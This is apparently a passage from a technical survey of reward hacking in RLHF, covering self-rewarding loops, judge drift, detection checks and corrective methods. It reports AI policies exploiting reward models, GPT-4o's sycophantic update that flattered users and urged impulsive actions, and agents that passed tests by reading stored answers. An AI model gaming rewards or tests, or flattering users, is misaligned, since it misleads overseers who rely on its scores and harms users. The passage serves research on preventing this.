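In the first main experiment, the policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space where the true reward had a single peak worth 10 points. Each of the 4,000 iterations added five newly labelled points. The reward model, a network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the latest 50. The standard policy approached the peak and then drifted away. With the correction, the policy settled close to the peak, but the correction used the true reward, which a developer would not know.

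Two simpler changes also worked. The collapse largely disappeared under standard training when the layers had 256 units instead of 32. With the small network, keeping the whole history of 20,000 points let the standard policy approach the peak, but keeping only the last 500 did not reliably help.

These results do not fit the toy recursion, because no bias passes from one round's labels to the next. More human labels of the same quality would not change the outcome if the reward model forgets them or lacks the capacity to fit them.

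#### The language-model test

The second experiment used Llama-3.2-1B as the policy. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight responses of at most 32 tokens, the program selected one, and the policy trained to imitate it. Standard training selected the response with the highest learned score. One variant added the correction, calculated from the true preferences (the "oracle"), and another estimated it from changes in the reward model's predictions between updates.

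| Comparison on 817 questions | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With oracle knowledge against standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Without oracle knowledge against standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and another language model judged the answers. Counting each tie as half a win, the win rates are 61.3% and 52.5%. The second is close to even. Gauthier and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.029. The two-sided value would be twice as large, about 0.06.

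The first comparison favours the corrected policy because the correction used the oracle's preferences on all eight candidates, while standard training used the oracle only to label the selected one. This advantage has little to do with foresight. A fairer baseline would also have given standard training eight labels per prompt.

The oracle was also a poor stand-in for a person, because it was a frozen copy of the same 1-billion-parameter model and preferred whichever response it assigned a higher probability. Only the last layer of the reward model was trainable, which leaves unusually little capacity. Gauthier and colleagues compared finished policies and did not track quality over the 500 steps, so they showed that the correction can help a small language model but not that the standard method collapsed.

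### Self-rewarding models

Yuan and colleagues reported in 2024 that a language model could improve over several rounds in a loop without outside labels, by judging its own responses and training on those judgments. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical guarantee for loops of this kind.

In their version the reward is the log-probability that the model gives to its own response:

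r(x, y) = log π(y | x)

The exact solution of the KL-regularised objective shows what this does. With the current policy as the reference, the next policy is proportional to

π(y | x) · exp(log π(y | x) / β) = π(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

Each round raises the model's answer probabilities to a power above 1 and rescales them. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 60% on one answer and 40% on the other. At β = 1, the first answer rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three, whether or not it is correct.

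The theorem of Fu and colleagues concerns this kind of confidence. It bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own favourite response a probability of at most 1 − δ:

share ≲ (1 / (γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2) ]

Here n is the number of examples per round, T is the number of rounds, and c is the lowest probability that the model gives its most likely response to any prompt in any round. The log-probability of the most likely response exceeds that of the second most likely by at least γ. κ₀ is large if the initial model gives its most likely responses low probability. The effect of κ₀ shrinks exponentially with T, so even if these probabilities start low, they become high within a few rounds.

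The bound does not include human preference. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not aim to fit an external preference, but they present the result as an explanation of alignment. It explains alignment only where the model's most probable response already tends to be the best one. That may be common in mathematics, where many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer and mistakes are spread across different wrong answers. On questions where a misconception is the most probable answer, the same loop reinforces it.

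The bound is also weak for long texts. If the favourite response has 100 tokens and each token has a probability of 90%, c is at most 0.000027. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the bound falls below 100% only with more than about 150,000 examples per round, even ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem also does not cover models that judge their responses by reading and rating them, such as Yuan and colleagues' model.

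In the terms of the toy recursion, the amplification is 1 + 1/β when bias is measured as the difference in log-probability between two answers. At β = 1 the bias doubles every round, and there are no human labels to limit its growth.

### When repeated training leaves a trait unchanged

Other loops amplify much less. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and superstitious optimism, and then trained each generation on the previous one's outputs. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. They counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points out of 100 higher than in the first model with the trait.

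When each new model imitated documents from its predecessor, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Imitating chat responses gave similar results, and small changes in the setup could eliminate the exceptions. In one setup, a superstitious trait grew when the first model had learned it from 24 examples, but with 26 examples it faded almost to nothing by the sixth cycle. With more data, traits persisted for up to 20 cycles without growing. When traits did grow, the text usually deteriorated, in one case into strings of lucky emojis.

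Preference training gave different results. Roe and colleagues used DPO with the latest model's responses as preferred and the original model's as rejected. When training continued from the latest weights, optimism and a mystical, effusive tone grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. The exception was training on a large dataset with a constant learning rate, and even then the growth stopped after the second cycle.

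The results probably differ because a model that imitates moderately optimistic text learns to match its level of optimism. A comparison shows only which response is more optimistic, not how optimistic a response should be, so a model that learns to prefer more optimistic responses can become more optimistic than both of the responses it compared.

This is reassuring about ordinary fine-tuning on AI-written text but less so about RLHF, which trains on preferences. The setup was also artificial, because the newest model's response was always labelled the preferred one. Real people or a sensible judge would presumably start rejecting the responses at some point as the model talked mystically about the Spiral. Still, the experiments with reward models and with DPO both favour restarting from the original policy, even though they used different traits, models and training methods.

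### Judges that go out of date

The same AI judge may be less accurate in the fourth round than in the first. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on responses from older, weaker models and tested them on responses from newer, stronger ones. The older models solved 17 to 26% of a set of hard mathematics problems, and the newer ones solved 42 to 50%. Each comparison paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model, so the correct label was always known.

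All three judges, under all three training methods, were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on the newer responses than on the older ones. Some of this drop could be because stronger models make subtler mistakes. But retraining judges on the newer responses raised their accuracy on those responses by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so the old training data was also part of the cause. The gain was at most 2 points for judges trained only to imitate good verdicts and at least 4 points for those trained with DPO.

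Judges trained on newer responses handled older ones fairly well, scoring between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on the older ones. Training first on old and then on new responses gave the best balance. The judges did worse on questions they had not seen in training, so a new set of prompts can make a judge perform worse even if the policy stays the same.

These experiments used problems with checkable answers and compared different generations of models, which may differ more than models from successive rounds of one training run. Human preference data could become outdated faster or more slowly. Even so, developers should not use a disagreement rate measured in the first round as the correction for the fourth.

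### Looking for the largest errors

Labelling a random sample of the current policy's responses finds the errors it makes use of now. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose searching for errors before the policy finds them. Their main setting is a learned dynamics model, and they choose the model that solves

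min over models of max over policies | V_π(real) − V_π(model) |

where V_π is the value of policy π. One player looks for the policy whose value the model gets most wrong. The other collects real data where that policy goes and corrects the model. Dann and colleagues prove that the search is itself a reinforcement learning problem, with the model's one-step error as the reward, and that the alternation converges under their assumptions. In continuous control tasks, it reduced prediction error in the regions that matter by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

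They present the same framework as a remedy for reward hacking in RLHF. The search there would look for a policy that maximises the average difference between learned and true reward over its responses. The policy must also stay within a set distance of the reference policy, or the search will end in gibberish that no real training run would produce.

The obstacle is that an agent can observe the real environment's next state by taking a step, while finding the true reward of a response requires a human judgement. A developer would have to search using a substitute for the true error, such as the gap between the reward model's scores and those of a judge model that has the correct answers. People would then label the responses the search finds. The search would miss errors that both models share.

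Such a search could also find good responses that the reward model underrates, which ordinary sampling is bad at finding. If the policy writes a response once in 10,000 times, 5,000 pairs have a 63% chance of containing it. If the reward model underrates that response by one point, the optimal policy at β = 0.2 makes it about 148 times rarer relative to equally good responses that are scored correctly, and the next round will almost certainly miss it. Li, Oh and Li prove that a common remedy, adding an exploration bonus to the reward model's training, has no effect on the policy under a standard KL penalty. Their own version of the bonus favours responses that the reference policy rarely writes.

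Labels from a targeted search help repair the reward model, but they overrepresent its errors, so the developer still needs a random sample to estimate the disagreement rate.

### Deciding when a round needs people

Before each round, people should label a random sample of the current policy's responses, including some pairs with one new response and one from the reference policy. The reward model and the AI judge then label the same pairs. Comparing their accuracy on each task with the previous round's indicates what the next round needs.

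| Result on the new human labels | Likely cause | What the next round needs |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model has become less accurate and the judge has not | The reward model has not seen these responses | New AI labels, corrected with the human ones |
| The judge has become less accurate or more biased | The judge is out of date or has learned from the loop | More human labels on the affected tasks, then a retrained or different judge |
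| The reward model stays wrong after training on correct labels for similar responses | Too little capacity or too little of the label history | A larger reward model and all earlier human labels |
| Neither has changed | The sample reveals no new problem | No human labels beyond this check |

The check needs many labels to detect a small change. If accuracy is about 75% and each round has 200 pairs, the margin of error on a change in accuracy is almost 9 percentage points, which is larger than any of the losses Singh and colleagues measured. Detecting a change of 3 points takes about 1,700 pairs per round. For a small developer, pooling several rounds may be the only affordable way to see a slow trend.

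Some events justify a new batch of human labels before any decline is measured. These include a new type of task, a change in the judge or its instructions, and a policy whose KL divergence from the last policy with human-labelled outputs exceeds the limit for a single round. If a program can check the answers, people can concentrate on what it does not check, such as tone or completeness.

If the judge is built from the policy itself, humans need to check its verdicts in every round. The verdicts may become more consistent and confident over successive rounds, but this would also happen if the self-rewarding model were converging on a wrong answer.

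## Detecting and correcting exploitation during training

A policy can learn to exploit its reward model within a single round, before the next scheduled batch of human labels. The learned reward can't reveal this on its own, because it rises both when responses improve and when the policy exploits the reward model's errors. A developer needs other measurements, running those that take few resources on every training batch and the more demanding ones at saved checkpoints.

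### Length and format

The easiest check is to track simple statistics about the responses. For each type of prompt, a program can record their average length, the share with headings or lists, the share that are refusals, and how often the same phrases recur, then compare these figures with the reference policy's. This catches common symptoms such as padding and stock phrases. A change in these figures alone doesn't prove exploitation, since some prompts need longer answers. If learned reward has risen by two points overall but by only half a point among responses of similar length, most of the gain accompanied changes in length, and people should check whether the extra text is useful.

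Counting misses anything nobody thought to count. A confident wrong answer can have the same length and layout as a correct one.

The counts should include failures in the scoring program itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model rewrote the instructions for a second model that rated code from 1 to 5. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, so the judge's output contained no ratings and the scoring program recorded each missing rating as a 3. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the system adopted the broken instructions. A count of unreadable verdicts would have revealed the failure immediately. The system did not use reinforcement learning, but a policy in training could exploit the same default.

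### Disagreement among reward models

The next check measures disagreement among several reward models, usually trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. As with ensembles of dynamics models, growing disagreement suggests that the policy has moved beyond what the reward models' training data covers.

The raw spread of their scores is a poor measure of this. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the scores of two equally good reward models can differ by a constant. If one model scores two responses 3 and 2 and another scores them 8 and 7, the models' scores are five points apart, but both put the first response one point ahead. The developer should compare the gap each model puts between the two responses.

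Disagreement doesn't reveal errors that all the models share, such as a bias towards length in their common labels.

### A judge that plays no part in training

An outside judge can catch errors specific to the reward model. If learned reward keeps rising while the policy's win rate under the judge falls, the policy is probably exploiting the reward model. The judge should come from a different model family and have different instructions. It becomes less independent if the developer uses it to choose settings or checkpoints, because that selection is a weak form of training against the judge.

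This check misses biases that the judge shares with the reward model, such as a preference for confident, well-formatted text. It also misses mistakes that the judge can't recognise.

### Blind human comparisons

People who compare responses without knowing which policy wrote them can catch errors that all the models share. The number of comparisons they need to make is

n = (1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

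where p is the true win rate. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm when the policies are equally good. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a win rate of 55%,

n = (0.98 + 0.42)² / 0.0025 ≈ 780

It takes about 190 comparisons to distinguish 60% from 50%, and about 4,900 to distinguish 52% from 50%.

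Testing whether the policy has got worse takes fewer human comparisons if two checkpoints are compared directly than if each is compared with the reference policy. Suppose the win rate against the reference policy has fallen from 60% to 55%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, people would then prefer the earlier checkpoint to the later one about 55% of the time. Detecting that preference directly takes about 780 comparisons, while detecting the fall in win rate takes about 1,530 for each checkpoint.

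These numbers assume a different prompt for each comparison and no ties. If people call a quarter of the pairs ties, they need to see about 1,040 pairs. Repeated testing also raises the chance of at least one false alarm, to 40% over ten independent checks at 5% significance. Testing each at 0.5% keeps that chance below 5%, but each check then takes about 1,330 comparisons.

Blind comparisons can still miss rare failures and mistakes that people can't check. People may also like the feature the policy is exploiting.

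### How high accuracy can hide an error

A reward model can have excellent average accuracy at scoring good outputs above bad ones and still fail on exactly the cases that training makes more common. Developers often trust a reward model because of this average.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight video frames and the instruction. Luo and colleagues trained the policy with PPO for 40 iterations of 126 attempts, then measured success on 512 test attempts using the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which Robometer did not see.

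At the start, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%, a wrong-object failure. Training on Robometer's scores raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. A developer who watched only the success rate would have seen the improvement and missed the rise in failures. Training on the simulator's own measure of task completion raised successes by 13.9 points and left wrong-object failures almost unchanged. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had the same fault as Robometer. On a real robot, wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on task completion.

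Robometer had looked accurate. For a random success and a random failure by the initial policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. For a success and a wrong-object failure, the figure was 54%, close to chance. The overall accuracy is a weighted average:

overall accuracy = λ · (accuracy against wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) · (accuracy against other failures)

Here λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object, 72 out of 424, or 17%. Robometer's accuracy was 0.539 on these failures and 0.914 on the others, which were easy to recognise, so its overall accuracy was 0.17 · 0.539 + 0.83 · 0.914 = 0.85. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall accuracy would still have been 76%.

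The exact solution of the KL-regularised objective explains why these failures grew. It weights each output's original probability by exp(score/β), so under light training a kind of output becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. If each attempt got the average score for its kind and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%, while low-scoring failures would become less common. Under stronger optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages. In some runs with a more restricted training method, wrong-object failures had the highest scores, and the success rate fell.

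This suggests a check that developers can run before training. They can label a few hundred of the initial policy's outputs by type of failure, score them with the reward model, and see whether any type of failure scores above the overall average. Luo and colleagues used a version of this check to correctly predict whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In a second task, where the robot had to stack a particular cube, they compared the scores of wrong-object stacks with those of correct stacks instead of the overall average, because the policy chose cubes by position and one kind of stack directly replaced the other. The check flagged one of three arrangements. Training raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

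The check covers only types of failure that somebody has thought to label. For a language model, these might include confident wrong answers, unnecessary refusals and agreement with a user's mistake.

### A task-specific verifier as a control

To test whether a better reward would prevent the failure, Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier (the verifier) to recognise success on the drawer task. They used 384 labelled attempts, including some by policies that had already trained on a learned reward. The verifier gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.05, below the overall average of 0.12, so under the rule these failures would not be expected to become more common. This experiment started from a different policy than the first experiment did.

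| Reward used in training | Change in successes (percentage points) | Change in wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Verifier | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Robometer's score times the verifier's | +15.5 | −0.6 |
| Task completion, from the simulator | +13.3 | −1.6 |

The falls in wrong-object failures are within the margin of error, but the difference between Robometer alone and the product of the two scores exceeds it. Keeping Robometer in the reward brought no measurable benefit over using the verifier alone. The verifier works for only one task and its labels came from the simulator, so the experiment shows that the reward caused the problem more than it provides a general remedy.

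Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no labels. After each attempt, they returned the objects not named in the instruction to their starting positions in the simulator, re-rendered the images and scored them with Robometer, so opening the wrong drawer earned no reward. Starting from the first initial policy, this raised successes by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9. A rough equivalent for a language model would be removing compliments from a response before scoring it.

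### Conservative scoring with ensembles

Other corrections do not require the developer to know the failure in advance. An early one, from Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, turns disagreement among reward models into a lower score. *Worst-case optimisation* uses the lowest score in the ensemble. *Uncertainty-weighted optimisation* uses

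average score − λ · (variance of the scores)

where λ now sets the size of the penalty. Suppose five models score one response 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score another 2.5. A plain average favours the first response, 3 to 2.5. The worst-case rule gives it 2, and the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 0.5 gives it 1, so both favour the second response.

Coste and colleagues tested these rules with a gold reward model in place of people and 25% of the labels reversed. Both rules eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. With PPO they reduced it, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the policy's final quality.

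Later work found that ensembles reduce exploitation but don't eliminate it. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), Eisenstein and colleagues showed in 2024 that policies still exploit misleading features when all ensemble members agree on them. Coste and colleagues had trained all their ensemble members on the same data, which makes such agreement likely. If all five models give a response a score of 7, neither conservative rule lowers that score, even if it is too high.

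### Limiting what the reward model learns

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, change the reward model instead. Their model, InfoRM, first compresses each response into a short numerical summary with some random noise, then predicts the score from the summary alone. For each comparison, training maximises

log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − c · (KL divergence of both summaries from a standard normal distribution)

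The second term penalizes the information the summary carries, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The model therefore tends to keep features that help predict the labels and drop the rest. This *information bottleneck* can remove accidental patterns, but if people consistently chose longer answers, length predicts their labels and the model will tend to keep it.

GPT-4 rated answers to helpfulness prompts from a Llama2-7B policy trained on InfoRM better than those from one trained on an ordinary reward model in 58.5% of comparisons, and worse in 13.9%. Yet the two reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out helpfulness comparisons, at 73.7% and 73.6%. On harmlessness prompts, InfoRM policies still showed some exploitation late in training. With Qwen2.5-7B, the InfoRM policy won 29.7% of comparisons on these prompts and lost 37.8% against a policy trained on an ordinary reward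 model with a KL penalty. With an added penalty for responses with unusual summaries, the InfoRM policy won 33.9% and lost 27.1%.

Unusual summaries can also be a warning sign of exploitation. Miao and colleagues count a response as an outlier if its summary is so far from the reference policy's summaries that fewer than 1% of ordinary responses should be as far away. The share of outliers stayed low early in training and rose sharply as exploitation appeared. They used GPT-4 to identify exploitation from a list of known symptoms, including excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition, so it is unclear how well the measure would catch a new kind. The measure also depends on the bottleneck, since outliers in an ordinary reward model's activations did not reliably correspond to exploitation.

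### Discounting updates that could easily reverse

Ono and colleagues change how much each response affects the policy, without changing the reward model. Their training algorithm samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each response's score to get that response's *advantage*. The sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the response more or less likely, so an error that flips the sign trains the policy in the wrong direction.

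The method estimates how small an error would be enough to do this:

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

Here h is the list of features from which the reward model's last layer calculates the score, and h̄ is the average of these features over the group. Δ is the smallest change in the last layer's weights that could reverse the sign. Training then multiplies the advantage by

1 − ε/Δ

where ε is the size of error to guard against. Suppose two responses each have an advantage of 0.5 and ε is 0.1. If the first is at a distance of 2 from the group's average features, Δ is 0.25 and its advantage shrinks to 0.3. If the second is at a distance of 10, Δ is 0.05 and its advantage becomes −0.5. The policy learns to avoid the second response, although the reward model scored it above average.

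On Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter policy, reweighted training raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 15.7% to 60.0%, while standard training raised it to 21.0%. A gold reward model judged the results. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy from another family, reweighting brought no gain on this task (66.0%, against 66.9% for standard training). On general instructions, standard training lowered that policy's win rate from 37.8% to 26.9%, while reweighted training raised it to 48.6%. The benefit was largest when the reward model had few labels.

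With a very weak KL penalty, the method collapsed just as standard training did. Ono and colleagues also chose every method's settings by the gold model's win rate. A developer would have to use human comparisons instead. The method guards only against fragile signs, so if the reward model strongly and consistently overrates flattery, a flattering response can have a large Δ and keep nearly its full weight.

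### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues use a fast reward model for familiar pairs of responses and send unfamiliar pairs to a slower, stronger judge. The reward model reads both responses together and predicts the difference in reward. It also estimates how far the pair is from its training data. If this distance exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, judges which response is better, and the training algorithm uses that judgment in place of the predicted difference.

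The distance measures a lack of training data, not how close two responses are in quality. When two responses are about equally good, a stronger judge has little to add. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) supports the distinction. Choosing cases for a stronger judge by the margin between scores captured only 5% of the possible gain, while asking the first judge for confidence intervals and choosing the cases with the widest intervals captured 26%.

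On RM-Bench, a test designed to separate content from style, the reward model alone was right 68.0% of the time. Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for the same number of random pairs and 88.1% for all pairs. The effect on trained policies was much smaller. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by a language model, the policy's win rate rose from 28.1% without DeepSeek-R1 to 29.8% when DeepSeek-R1 handled the most uncertain 18% of pairs during training. Choosing pairs at random gave 28.5%.

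Routing uncertain pairs to a stronger judge cannot catch the reward model's errors on pairs that resemble its training data, and the policy inherits the judge's biases on every pair the judge decides. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to people, whose labels could also improve the reward model.

### Repairing a reward function

A reward that goes wrong in a few situations may not need replacing. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the original reward and learn a correction g from preferences:

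repaired reward = original reward + g

Each cycle trains a policy on the current reward and collects preferences between its behaviour and a reference policy's. The method then fits g, a correction to the original reward, to these preferences with two penalties. The first keeps g near zero on pairs that the original reward ranked correctly. The second applies to pairs it ranked wrongly and keeps g near zero for the preferred behaviour, so the easiest way to fit the preference is to lower the score of the bad behaviour. This targets the usual source of exploitation, which is bad behaviour scoring too high. Both penalties fade over the cycles, in case the original reward is wrong in other ways.

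One of the four test environments was a simulated motorway where the original reward was the vehicles' average speed. The policy learned to block the on-ramp so that no slower traffic could join. The other three environments were pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a small grid world. In all four, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from preferences alone, and it usually needed fewer preferences. Without the two penalties, learning was less stable and the results were worse.

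The preferences came from the simulators' true rewards rather than from people, and the original rewards were hand-written formulas. The same kind of correction could be applied to a language model's reward model, but these experiments don't show how well it would work. In the insulin task, much longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse again.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

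Exploitation of this kind reached the public in April 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, released on 25 April, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, which took 24 hours according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*.

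The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI explained, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

A small change in weights can be enough to make the combined reward start to favour a behaviour, even when the separate signals stay the same. For illustration, suppose the primary signal takes off one point for flattery and the ratings add two. If the ratings have 20% of the weight, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.4 points. At 40%, flattery raises it by 0.2 points.

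OpenAI's offline evaluations did not catch the update's sycophancy before release. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company had told testers to focus on tone and style and had not explicitly asked them about sycophancy. Some testers said the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give different groups of users different versions, and the users' positive ratings persuaded it to release the update.

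The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this failure because people who reward flattery with a thumbs-up will probably also rate a flattering model highly in a test. All of this feedback came from people, so a higher share of human feedback would not have helped. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It also said it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus, although many people had begun to ask for it.

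A narrow test could have caught the change. For example, a developer can ask the same factual question with and without a user's mistaken opinion, and count how often the opinion changes the answer. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it planned to steer the model away from sycophancy, partly by changing its training techniques and the standing instructions it gives the model.

### After an alarm

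When a check suggests exploitation, the first step is to pause training. A pause does little harm, while further training moves the policy towards the suspect outputs. A new sample of comparisons can then show whether the alarm was false.

If it was real, the developer should return to the last checkpoint at which the failure was no more common than in the reference policy. That checkpoint may come well before the overall win rate fell. In the drawer experiment, wrong-object failures were already growing at the first checkpoint Luo and colleagues evaluated, so only the initial policy was safe. Optimising more gently against the same reward model would have slowed the growth but not stopped it.

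People then need to label the affected outputs, paired with the earlier checkpoint's responses to the same prompts. Their instructions should name the suspected failure. The sample should also include cases where the suspect behaviour is right, such as agreeing with a user who is correct. Otherwise, the reward model may learn to penalise all agreement. If the original human ratings caused the failure, the new labels have to come from different people or a different question, such as asking users a week later whether the advice helped instead of relying on an immediate thumbs-up.

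The developer can now retrain the reward model on these labels and the earlier human ones, leaving out any ratings that caused the failure. The check from *CriticHack* is worth repeating on the checkpoint's outputs before policy training restarts. If the failure still scores above the average, the reward model is not ready.

The final test needs prompts that were not used in training or diagnosis, blind comparisons, and a separate count of the original failure. Wahi's system keeps such a set of test cases hidden from the models that propose changes, and it returns to the last good version after three failed repair attempts. It also includes cases that no honest system can pass, so a perfect score indicates cheating. Earlier, agents had reached a 100% pass rate by reading stored answers, when their true rate was 68%.
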